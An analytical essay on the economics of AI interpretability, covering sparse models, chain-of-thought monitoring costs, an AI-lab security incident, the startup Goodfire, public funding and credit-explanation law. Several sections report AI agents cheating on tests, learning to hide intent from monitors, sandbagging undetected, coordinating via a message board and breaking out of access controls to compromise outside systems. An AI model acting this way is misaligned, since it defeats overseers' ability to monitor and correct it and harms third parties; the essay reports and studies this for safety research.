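Researchers use autoencoders to interpret a model after it has been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao's group at OpenAI tried to train models that are easier to read from the start. Transformers are the networks behind today's language models, and their weights are the learned numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network influences another. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly all the weights are in use, and the same weight can contribute differently to many behaviours. Gao's group forced most of the weights to zero during training, so that each part of the model connected to only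 a few others.

They then gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed every part the model could do without. The remaining parts, the circuit for that task, were about 16 times smaller than the circuit in a dense model that predicted text about equally well. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance collapsed, which is good evidence that the model relied on the circuit to do the task.

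*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the idea to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The experiments used small models, including one for code and one for simple stories, so they don't show that a frontier model would become equally interpretable.

Gao's group estimated that readable models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because today's chips are inefficient at calculations with scattered zeros. By Leike's measure, that is a performance tax of 9,900% to 99,900%, far above the 10% he thought might be prohibitive for a product.

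A company might be able to get round this by selling a dense model and studying a readable counterpart, which would turn a performance tax into a development tax. Gao's group also trained sparse models together with "bridges", simple conversions between their activations and those of an existing dense model. Researchers can use the bridges to run some layers from one model and some from the other, and the combination still predicts text well. But at the current ratio, a counterpart as able as a dense model that cost $100m would cost at least $10bn. Unless the method becomes far more efficient, the readable model has to be much weaker than the product researchers would use it to explain.

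### The monitorability tax

Reasoning models gave OpenAI a much cheaper way to read its models, because a second language model can check their chain of thought and flag anything suspicious.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, measured how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor catch cheating. The model was learning to program and had found ways to pass the tests without doing the work. A monitor that saw only its actions and answers caught 60% of the cheating. A monitor that also saw the chain of thought caught 95%, although it ran on GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it was monitoring.

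The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This worked at first, but with more training the model learned to cheat without writing down its intention, and the monitor became much less useful. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to leave the chain of thought alone and accept the resulting loss, which they called a monitorability tax. The tax is a forgone benefit, because the company gives up a quick way to improve behaviour, and sometimes performance, so that it can still see when something is wrong.

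Monitorability can also require more compute. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, getting the same ability and a more informative chain of thought but paying more for each answer. An answer's cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the smaller model had half the parameters but needed three times the tokens, each answer would cost 1.5 times as much, a tax of 50%. These numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be very favourable to keep the tax under Leike's 10%.

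*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes reducing the tax by making monitorability an explicit goal in the last stage of training. If this works at scale, most of the tax would be a one-off during development. The method would need careful checking, because Baker and colleagues showed that a model trained to satisfy a monitor can learn to appear honest without being honest.

### What OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra

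In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial and present at most output lengths.

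Astra also had much more control over what it wrote while reasoning, scoring 60.9% against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. The rise is a setback for monitoring, though Forkast treats it as an improvement. Written reasoning is informative partly because models have been bad at editing it.

OpenAI also had some reassuring findings. The evasion mostly occurred when testers had told Astra to do it, and nobody had seen it hide messages inside innocent-looking text. This suggests that Astra can conceal only fairly simple reasoning, because it still needs to write down its working on harder problems. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

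The lower number of flags is hard to interpret, because if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote, a model that wrote less incriminating text would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing the card, it revised the section on models that reason about how they will be graded, to emphasise that it had measured only the reasoning they put into words. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

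OpenAI released Astra despite the loss of monitorability, so it did not treat a readable chain of thought as a condition of release. It may not have had an equally capable version whose reasoning was easier to read. It did run misalignment monitors on all of Astra's external tool use, which it says takes significant compute. It also concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

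### When cheap monitoring stops working

Chain-of-thought monitors and interpretability tools are partly substitutes, so a company will use monitors first because they are cheaper, and pay for interpretability only to catch what the monitors miss.

The figures from Baker and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. When the chain of thought is informative, the monitor misses 5 cheats in every 100. If the chain of thought became useless, the monitor would have only the model's actions to go on and would miss 40. An interpretability tool that caught half of whatever the monitor missed would catch 2.5 more cheats in the first case and 20 in the second, so the same tool would be worth eight times as much to the company. The 2025 experiment covered one kind of cheating by one model, and Astra's chain of thought is still far from useless, so the real increase so far is probably much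 smaller.

The two methods also help each other, which is a reason not to delay building probes. A linear probe needs examples of misbehaviour to learn from, and the cheapest way to find them is to have a language model search written reasoning for admissions. A company that starts building probes only after its models stop writing such admissions will have a harder time labelling the data and checking the probes.

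### The breaches of July 2026

During internal cybersecurity tests two months before Astra's release, OpenAI's AI agents got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They shared discoveries through an improvised message board and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

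The agents were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that should have given up kept looking for answers elsewhere, including on systems unrelated to the test.

OpenAI could have caught this without interpretability. The agents described what they were doing in their chains of thought, and some wrote that it was probably unauthorised. The company already had monitors that read such reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor with the incident in mind. An internal team also noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders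 who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about it.

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release, moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It put significantly more compute into chain-of-thought monitoring and required it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. In Leike's terms, the delay was a large time-to-deployment tax, which Anthropic and Google could have exploited.

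Very little of this was spending on interpretability. As the economic models predict, OpenAI started with the cheapest forms of prevention, which were better isolation and monitors it already owned.

### The talks with Goodfire

OpenAI did look for help understanding why its models had behaved this way. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke several times that summer with Goodfire, an interpretability startup backed by Anthropic, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the breaches. The talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership. Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

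A price above $5bn is very large for this field. If each of the 100 to 200 researchers who study the internals of models costs $1m a year, the same money would pay for all of them for 25 to 50 years. But unlike a research budget, an acquisition price also buys the startup's staff, software and future sales and keeps them from competitors, and the buyer usually pays part of it in its own shares. OpenAI only explored the purchase, so the figure is an upper range for what it might have paid, not evidence that it would have paid that much.

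Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI had owned Goodfire, it would have had trouble selling to OpenAI's rivals, and OpenAI could have kept the startup's findings private. As an independent company, Goodfire can use what it learns from one customer to help others, within the limits of confidentiality. Its refusal is therefore good for the social return on its research, whatever its owners intended.

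But an independent Goodfire still needed OpenAI's permission to study its closed models, and the two companies reached an agreement in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Goodfire's researchers would work inside OpenAI, alongside three groups of evaluators with other tasks. The Goodfire researchers will use their company's software to examine the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment.

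OpenAI presents all four arrangements as independent assessments, but Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks the programme as a whole is weaker than what Altman promised in September, which was embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's public promise in 2023 was also simpler and larger than what followed.

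Contract work is the more interesting description for the alignment tax, because a contractor who finds faults in a training run helps OpenAI make a better model, which is an alignment windfall. An outside assessment mainly produces information for the public.

OpenAI also had a reason to think Goodfire's methods were relevant. In September, Goodfire published *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which opens with the example of the July breach. Reward hacking means getting a high score by unintended means, as the agents had tried to do. Goodfire found a clear signal in models' activations when they do this and trained probes to detect it while a model is running. Such probes could keep working even if models stopped describing their cheating in words. The paper was also good advertising for Goodfire because it came out two months after the most famous example of reward hacking.

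### Incidents or forecasts

OpenAI's 20% compute pledge in 2023 rested on a forecast that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. The team it was meant for never got close to that share. In 2026, after a break-in that killed nobody, OpenAI delayed its training runs and discussed spending billions on an interpretability company.

A company unsure how much danger it faced could reasonably react like this. Suppose managers think there is a 90% chance that their safeguards are good, which would make the probability of a serious incident 1% a year, and a 10% chance that they are poor, which would make it 20%. Their overall estimate is then 2.9% a year. If an incident happens in the first year, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the safeguards are poor from 10% to 69%, and the estimate for the next year rises to about 14%. Preventing incidents is then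 worth almost five times as much. Managers who had already been sure that the safeguards were poor would have kept their estimate at 20%. OpenAI's large reaction therefore suggests that its leaders had not fully believed their own warnings, or had not acted on them.

But other things changed at the same time. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes OpenAI as rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among employees and others. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details of the breach, while Brockman said the company was still investigating. Anthropic's promise to embed independent evaluators pressured Altman to match it. The incident probably increased some of this pressure, so these explanations are hard to separate from it.

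Astra is a better counterexample. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of that model's capabilities, separately from the incident. Tests had shown that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems, and OpenAI encrypted the model, restricted its internal use and paid to monitor it before it had caused any accident of its own. OpenAI was responding to a forecast of harm, but one based on measurements of a particular model it was about to release, whereas the 2023 warning concerned a system that nobody had built.

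The loss of monitorability may matter more for interpretability than the breaches. The July agents had written down their plans, so the incident was mainly a reason to read what models write, while Astra's results were a reason to look further inside them. The talks with Goodfire seem to have started before OpenAI published those results, although its leaders may already have known about them. A wish to explain the breaches could also have been enough to prompt the talks. Most likely, the incident made OpenAI willing to spend much more on safety in general, and OpenAI directed some of that money to interpretability because its cheapest monitoring method was becoming less effective.

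A company can also withdraw funding it provided after an accident. In the example above, ten years without another incident would bring the managers' estimate back down to about 5%, even if their systems were no safer. A research programme that needs most of a decade to produce results could lose its funding well before it does so. Goodfire's work on training runs is less likely to lose funding this way, because OpenAI would have a reason to keep paying for it as long as it produced better models.

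## Startups, public money and labs that publish little

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for interpretability with money they raised or earned for other purposes. Goodfire, the startup that turned OpenAI down, has no other business, so it is a better test of whether the research has a market.

### Who has invested in Goodfire

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. McGrath had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. According to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, Ho argued in December 2023 that for-profit companies could grow far faster than non-profits and would bring a different pool of money into AI safety.

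Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $7m seed round for Goodfire in August 2024. Menlo Ventures led a $50m round less than a year after Goodfire was founded, and *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the other investors. In February 2026 B Capital led a $150m round that valued the company at $1.25bn. The investors in that round included Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. That summer OpenAI discussed a price at least four times higher, according to The Information.

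The three rounds total $207m, enough to pay the field's estimated 100 to 200 full-time researchers $1m each for at least a year.

Venture capital suits research with an uncertain return, because a fund spreads its money over many companies and expects most of them to fail. If Goodfire has a 5% chance of one day being worth $25bn and is otherwise worthless, $1.25bn is a fair price, ignoring the years investors would wait for a return. A lab manager who has to defend each team's budget separately would find that bet harder to make. But investors count only what Goodfire itself can earn, so their money doesn't narrow the gap between the private and social return on research.

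Anthropic's stake in a supplier narrows the gap slightly, because Anthropic gains a little whenever a rival becomes a customer, whereas it gets nothing when a rival uses research it has published. Amodei gave a different reason for investing. He said mechanistic interpretability is "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

No other interpretability startup in Contrary Research's 2025 profile had raised a comparable amount. Tilde, which began with a similar product, had raised $8m and was moving towards infrastructure for training interpretability tools. Wisent, which sells software for reading and changing a model's activations, had raised at most £500,000. Investors seem to have made one large investment in the field and a few small ones.

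### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire's first product, Ember, let developers find features in an open model and turn them up or down. Goodfire charged from $0.35 per million tokens for a small model to $1.90 for a large one. In April 2026 it released Silico, in which an AI agent plans and runs interpretability experiments on the customer's own model. Goodfire says Silico can find faults in training data, diagnose a model that behaves oddly, and guide further training.

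Silico costs business customers $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, and a project staffed by Goodfire's researchers can cost more than $1m. Goodfire also plans discounts and grants for safety researchers.

If investors will pay 20 times annual revenue, which is generous, a valuation of $1.25bn requires revenue of $62.5m a year. At these prices, the company would need about 5,200 Silico users or about 60 large research projects a year. Since 5,200 is at least 26 times the number of people who do this kind of research full time, most of those users would have to be ordinary machine-learning engineers who want a better model.

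In one demonstration, a model advised a company not to disclose that its AI deceived users in 0.3% of cases. When Goodfire's researchers strengthened some neurons linked to transparency, the model changed its answer nine times out of ten. MIT Technology Review's *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* reports this example and quotes Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam. Bereska thinks Goodfire's tool, Silico, looks useful, but he says the company is only "adding precision to the alchemy" rather than doing engineering, as it claims. His caution seems right, because a changed answer to one question is weak evidence about how the model would behave in other situations.

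### Whether customers gain

Almost all the evidence comes from Goodfire, which has an obvious stake in the findings, but the company often publishes enough detail to show where a result is weak.

The best-documented commercial customer is Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that wanted to remove names, addresses and other personal details from messages before its AI agents processed them. Goodfire ran each message through a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained classifiers on that model's activations. To protect privacy, it could train them only on invented messages, but they had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

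Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that classifiers using sparse autoencoder features worked better on real messages than classifiers using the raw activations. Google DeepMind found the opposite with harmful requests. The tasks differed in several ways. For example, Goodfire's classifiers judged single tokens, and much of the text was in Japanese. On English text alone, the sparse autoencoder features had no advantage.

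Goodfire's method cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as asking language models of similar accuracy to check each message. It scored 96% on a measure that combines missed personal details and false alarms, while the small model it uses scored 51% when simply asked to find those details.

But Goodfire also tested a more conventional method, training a language model specifically for this task. This model was considerably smaller than the one Goodfire was probing, yet it found as many of the details as the sparse autoencoder when the match had to be exact, and more when a partial match counted. Goodfire concedes that some companies should use the conventional method. Goodfire's own method becomes more attractive to a customer with dozens of things to detect, because each extra probe costs almost nothing to run. Rakuten chose the sparse autoencoder, so it presumably valued this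 flexibility.

Goodfire's other main selling point is better training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to teach Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false statements, in these steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates which of them are false.
2. The model looks at each doubtful claim again and decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct it.
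3. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

All the probes learned from the judgments of a large model with web search. Once trained, they cost about 1/90 as much per correction as that model.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points came from the model becoming more truthful. Another 13 points came from claims that the model corrected. The remaining 35 came from inserting those corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made later mistakes less likely. A customer who used the trained model without the monitor would therefore see 90 false claims where there had been 100, compared with 42 under the complete system. The original model, with the same monitor but no extra training, achieved a reduction of about 31%.

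Training a model against a probe also risks teaching the model to fool the probe. OpenAI saw something similar when it penalised a model for suspicious reasoning. Prasad and colleagues reduce the risk by running the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training can change the activations that the probes read only by writing different text, though it might still find text that earns an undeserved score.

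The scientific results are the most unusual part of the business. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, had a 7-billion-parameter model that could detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Goodfire studied the model with probes and a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied mainly on the lengths of the fragments. Researchers had linked fragment length to cancer but had not studied it systematically in Alzheimer's. Goodfire then built a much simpler test from 11 measurements of length.

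Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports an AUROC of 0.78 for the simple test on patients from a separate study, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tests based on two kinds of measurement proposed by earlier researchers scored about 0.55. However, the separate study had only 25 people. The simple test's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and the older tests' intervals overlap much of that range. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. It calls the result the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a large AI model, but for now the result is a promising hypothesis that a larger study could confirm.

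Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* lists other gains, including about 30% more usable candidates from a model that designs materials. In another project, probes detected when a reasoning model had already reached its answer, so the company running it could stop it early and save up to 68% of the tokens. That would save any company with a large computing bill a lot of money, but it would not improve safety.

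The evidence suggests that customers gain from work on model internals, mainly through cheaper monitoring and better models. There is much weaker evidence that they would pay to find out whether a model is hiding something.

### Safety work that pays for itself

People at Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, have argued that the AI safety community should look for more "alignment windfalls", meaning safety work that a company expects to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. Companies are good at finding profitable ideas, but they can choose only among those they know about, so researchers can help by discovering windfalls and telling companies about them. Regulators and customers can also make safe approaches more profitable.

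Elicit presents itself as the main example. Its software breaks a research question into small steps that a person can check, because users who stake their reputations on the answers need to trust them. Making the product better is therefore mostly the same work as making it more transparent.

The argument is convincing about safety work that customers can notice, but its time limit excludes much of interpretability. Gao's attempt to reverse-engineer models completely has no chance of paying for itself within a year. The Elicit argument also includes two concessions: startups tend to plan only a month or two ahead, and a startup that discovered a windfall would have a reason to keep it secret, in which case only its own product would become safer.

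AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, compares alignment with clean energy. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30. For decades they looked like a luxury, but research, government support and mass production made them the cheapest option in many places. In 2015 Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, switched to renewable power because it was a good deal. AE Studio expects aligned AI to become competitive in the same way if governments and companies invest in it early, particularly in neglected ideas.

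The comparison with solar power supports public funding better than it supports leaving the problem to the market, because solar needed decades of subsidy before it could compete. Its price fell from $100 to $0.30 per watt over about 50 years, halving roughly every six years. That pace would be too slow for anyone who expects AGI within a decade. Nobody has a unit like the watt for measuring how well people understand a model, so it would be hard to tell whether the price of understanding was falling. A government would also struggle to distinguish alignment research from ordinary product development that a company had relabelled to get the subsidy.

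AE Studio supports its case with ten papers in which alignment methods seem to improve performance. One of them, a study by Lin and colleagues, found ways to reduce the tax of RLHF, though some of the tax remains.

### Does interpretability get funded because it speeds up AI?

If interpretability research is profitable because it makes models more capable, it might do more harm than good. Some people who worry about AI risk suspect that interpretability has come to dominate alignment research because labs benefit from understanding their models. In their view, labs neglect research that would be more useful for controlling a superintelligent AI but has no commercial use. As evidence, critics point to Hyena, a new model architecture whose designers drew on interpretability research.

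Other researchers reply that interpretability has led to no major advance in capabilities that wouldn't have happened without it. Any benefit has been diffuse, in the form of better intuitions about how neural networks learn. A company that follows its incentives closely should neglect such benefits, because it can't trace them to a particular team and its rivals share them. On this view, interpretability is popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, whereas many other alignment problems are so vague that working on them is miserable.

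Career prospects may also explain why interpretability attracts so many people, even if nobody profits from the research. Learning to take models apart also teaches the skills of a machine-learning engineer, a very well-paid job, so young researchers may choose the field partly as insurance. Labs also find its results easier to judge than philosophical arguments.

The reply is persuasive about the large labs up to 2025. Google DeepMind's team spent a year on sparse autoencoders that did not improve a product, and Anthropic started its research before it had a product to improve. The reply is less persuasive about Goodfire, which tells potential customers in *Build AI models the way you write software* that "the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable". A business that needs thousands of engineers as customers will work on whatever makes those engineers' models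 better.

Whether that is bad depends on how the same tools affect safety. Developers can use a method that shows what a model will learn from its training data to remove a dangerous tendency as easily as a harmless quirk. But in the race models, when something raises every team's capability, the teams can use the gain to move faster. The worry is reasonable, though the sums involved so far are tiny compared with what labs spend directly on capabilities.

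### Governments and charities

Public and charitable funders can pay for research that no customer wants to buy, which is where the standard case for subsidies is strongest.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the best-known early programme, Explainable AI, from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted models that people could understand but that were no less accurate, which would mean a lower performance tax. The teams worked mainly on systems that classify data or control autonomous machines. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred decisions that came with explanations. However, explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading them could make it worse. People may therefore pay for explanations that do not help them, so sales alone would not prove that interpretability works.

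The US government returned to the subject in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which says that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan recommends that DARPA start a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation, and that the government prioritise these subjects in its research strategy. It contains no budget for this work, so the recommendations, like OpenAI's compute pledge, cost almost nothing to make.

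Other funders have named amounts:

| Funder | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, 2024 | $9m | Shared equipment for studying the internals of large open models |
| Schmidt Sciences, February 2025 | $10m | 27 projects on the science of AI safety |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), February 2025 | About $40m planned | Technical safety research in 21 areas |
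| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, July 2025 | £15m, later £27m | Alignment research in about a dozen areas, including interpretability |

The public programmes in the table total roughly $95m, less than half of what Goodfire has raised. Most of that public money goes to research other than interpretability. The table leaves out smaller grants and the salaries of university staff, so the full total is higher. Even so, one startup can probably spend more on model internals than all these programmes combined.

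Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business supported the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6m. If several labs pay into one fund, each knows that its rivals are sharing the cost of findings that everyone can use. This is close to the solution derived from the economic models, although £5.6m is far too small a sum to affect OpenAI's position in the race.

Schmidt has funded the field both as a donor and as an investor in Goodfire. The grants can support work with no prospect of sales, while the return on the investment depends on customers eventually buying the product.

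### What outsiders can't study

Funding alone does not give university researchers access to the internals of Claude, Gemini or GPT-6, because their developers keep the parameters private. MIT Technology Review notes that Silico doesn't provide this access either, so most of its users will study open models.

Outside researchers can't study some of the most important questions about closed models. They can't check whether GPT-6 Astra represents a plan that it leaves out of its chain of thought, or repeat Anthropic's measurements of how often Claude recognises that it is being tested. They also can't see how a closed model changed during training, which would help explain where a dangerous tendency came from. They can develop methods on open models and hope that the labs will apply them, but if strange behaviour appears first in the most capable models, they will only be able to study it later.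 Goodfire's researchers now have access to OpenAI's models, but only on terms that OpenAI agreed to.

Large open models are also expensive to study. The National Science Foundation's $9m helps by letting researchers run experiments remotely on models too large for their own computers.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Most interpretability research by outsiders depends on models from companies that publish relatively little of it themselves. Goodfire used Meta's Llama for Rakuten and for Ember, and found a neuron connected with moral dilemmas in Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Outsiders can study these models because Meta and Alibaba released the parameters, which Anthropic and OpenAI mostly withhold for their own models.

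Meta has also done some of the research itself. In 2019 it released Captum, a free software library for explaining a model's predictions. In 2025 its researchers worked with the University of Edinburgh on a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning by examining the computation behind each step. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published almost no technical safety research by the end of 2025. In China, much of the published work comes from universities. For example, a group at Fudan University trained 256 sparse autoencoders on one of Meta's models and released them, a project similar to Gemma Scope.

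Independent ratings show a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded the leading developers twice in 2025. Anthropic came first both times with a C+, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu never got better than a D. The grades are only indirect evidence about interpretability because they also cover subjects such as security and whistleblowing. Graders also have more to reward when a company publishes more.

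Publication counts have a similar weakness. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They did not count papers from Meta, xAI or any Chinese company, so the figure can't show how far behind those companies were. They also warned that companies might stop publishing because of competition or concern for their reputations.

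A company can also use interpretability without writing about it. Google's misuse probes would work just as well if Google had never published a paper on them, and a competitor could have built its own from public descriptions. A lack of papers is better evidence that a company adds little to public knowledge than that it doesn't use interpretability.

For a company that releases its models openly, spending little on interpretability may make commercial sense, because outsiders will study the models without being paid and the company can read their results. But outsiders can start only after the release, when the public already has copies containing any dangerous flaw and the company cannot recall them.

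## Credit decisions: what a legal duty to explain has bought

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether or not doing so is profitable. Lending is therefore the closest thing to a long-running test of what companies do when a law requires explanations. Most credit models are tiny compared with a language model. They use a few dozen facts about an applicant, such as income and missed payments, to predict whether that person will repay.

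### The American duty to give reasons

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the rules that implement it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* says the duty is meant to make credit decisions more transparent and protect applicants from discrimination. A lender has 30 days to reply to a complete application. If it refuses, its letter must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The lender can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low.

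*Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, though listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the letter has to mention it, even if nobody can see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted ("length of residence" is enough), so it can comply fully without understanding why its model works.

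Machine learning made even this harder, because a lender may not know which factors led a complex model to refuse someone. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told such lenders they had to comply anyway. It would not accept the excuse that a technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). A second circular, published in the Federal Register (2024), added that lenders could not simply tick the nearest reason on the government's sample form if that reason was inaccurate.

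The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, mainly because it no longer wanted to issue guidance. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not question the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice. The circulars had only interpreted the duty, and the statute, the regulation and the commentary on reasons all remain. Lenders have lost a clear warning, which may matter to a company deciding how much to spend on compliance.

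A larger change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau removed liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy affects groups unequally without any intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two non-profits sued in October over all three changes. None of the changes concerns refusal letters, but the first removes another reason to study a model, because a lender that could be liable for unequal effects needs to know which factors produce them.

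The CFPB has found a new use for refusal letters. Its performance report for 2025 describes checking them as part of its work on "debanking", the refusal of financial services for political or similar reasons.

### What bank supervisors asked for

Banks also answered to their supervisors, who cared about losses as well as applicants. In 2011 the supervisors issued guidance that banks should have independent experts challenge their models and check that the design made sense. The guidance went further than Regulation B, because a list of four factors would not show an examiner whether a model would still work in a recession.

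The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still recommends expert challenge, but it sets no enforceable standards and states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one option for checking a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and promised a request for information about banks' use of AI.

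### Europe's broader right

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, even though her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

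The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in February 2025 what this means. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable way is to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

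This duty demands more than Regulation B, which never requires a lender to say how a factor counted. It also makes secrecy a weaker defence. However, the GDPR's main protections cover decisions made solely by automated means, so a lender might avoid them by having an employee make the final decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly closes that gap. Anyone whom a decision affects significantly and adversely can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played, even if a person took the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, except those that detect fraud. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, so Article 86 probably won't have much effect on lenders until then. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from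 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a similar right to an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess them.

### How lenders complied

The easiest way to comply was to keep using a scorecard. A scorecard gives points for each fact about the applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark, so the reasons for a refusal are the facts that lost the applicant the most points. Lenders used scorecards before the law because they were cheap and worked well. The duty to explain gave lenders a reason to keep them after more powerful methods became available.

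Some companies restricted complex models so that they could give reasons for the results. In 2018 Equifax, a credit bureau, introduced a neural network whose score could not fall when an input improved. An applicant therefore can't lose points for paying down a debt, and it is easier to identify which inputs lowered the score.

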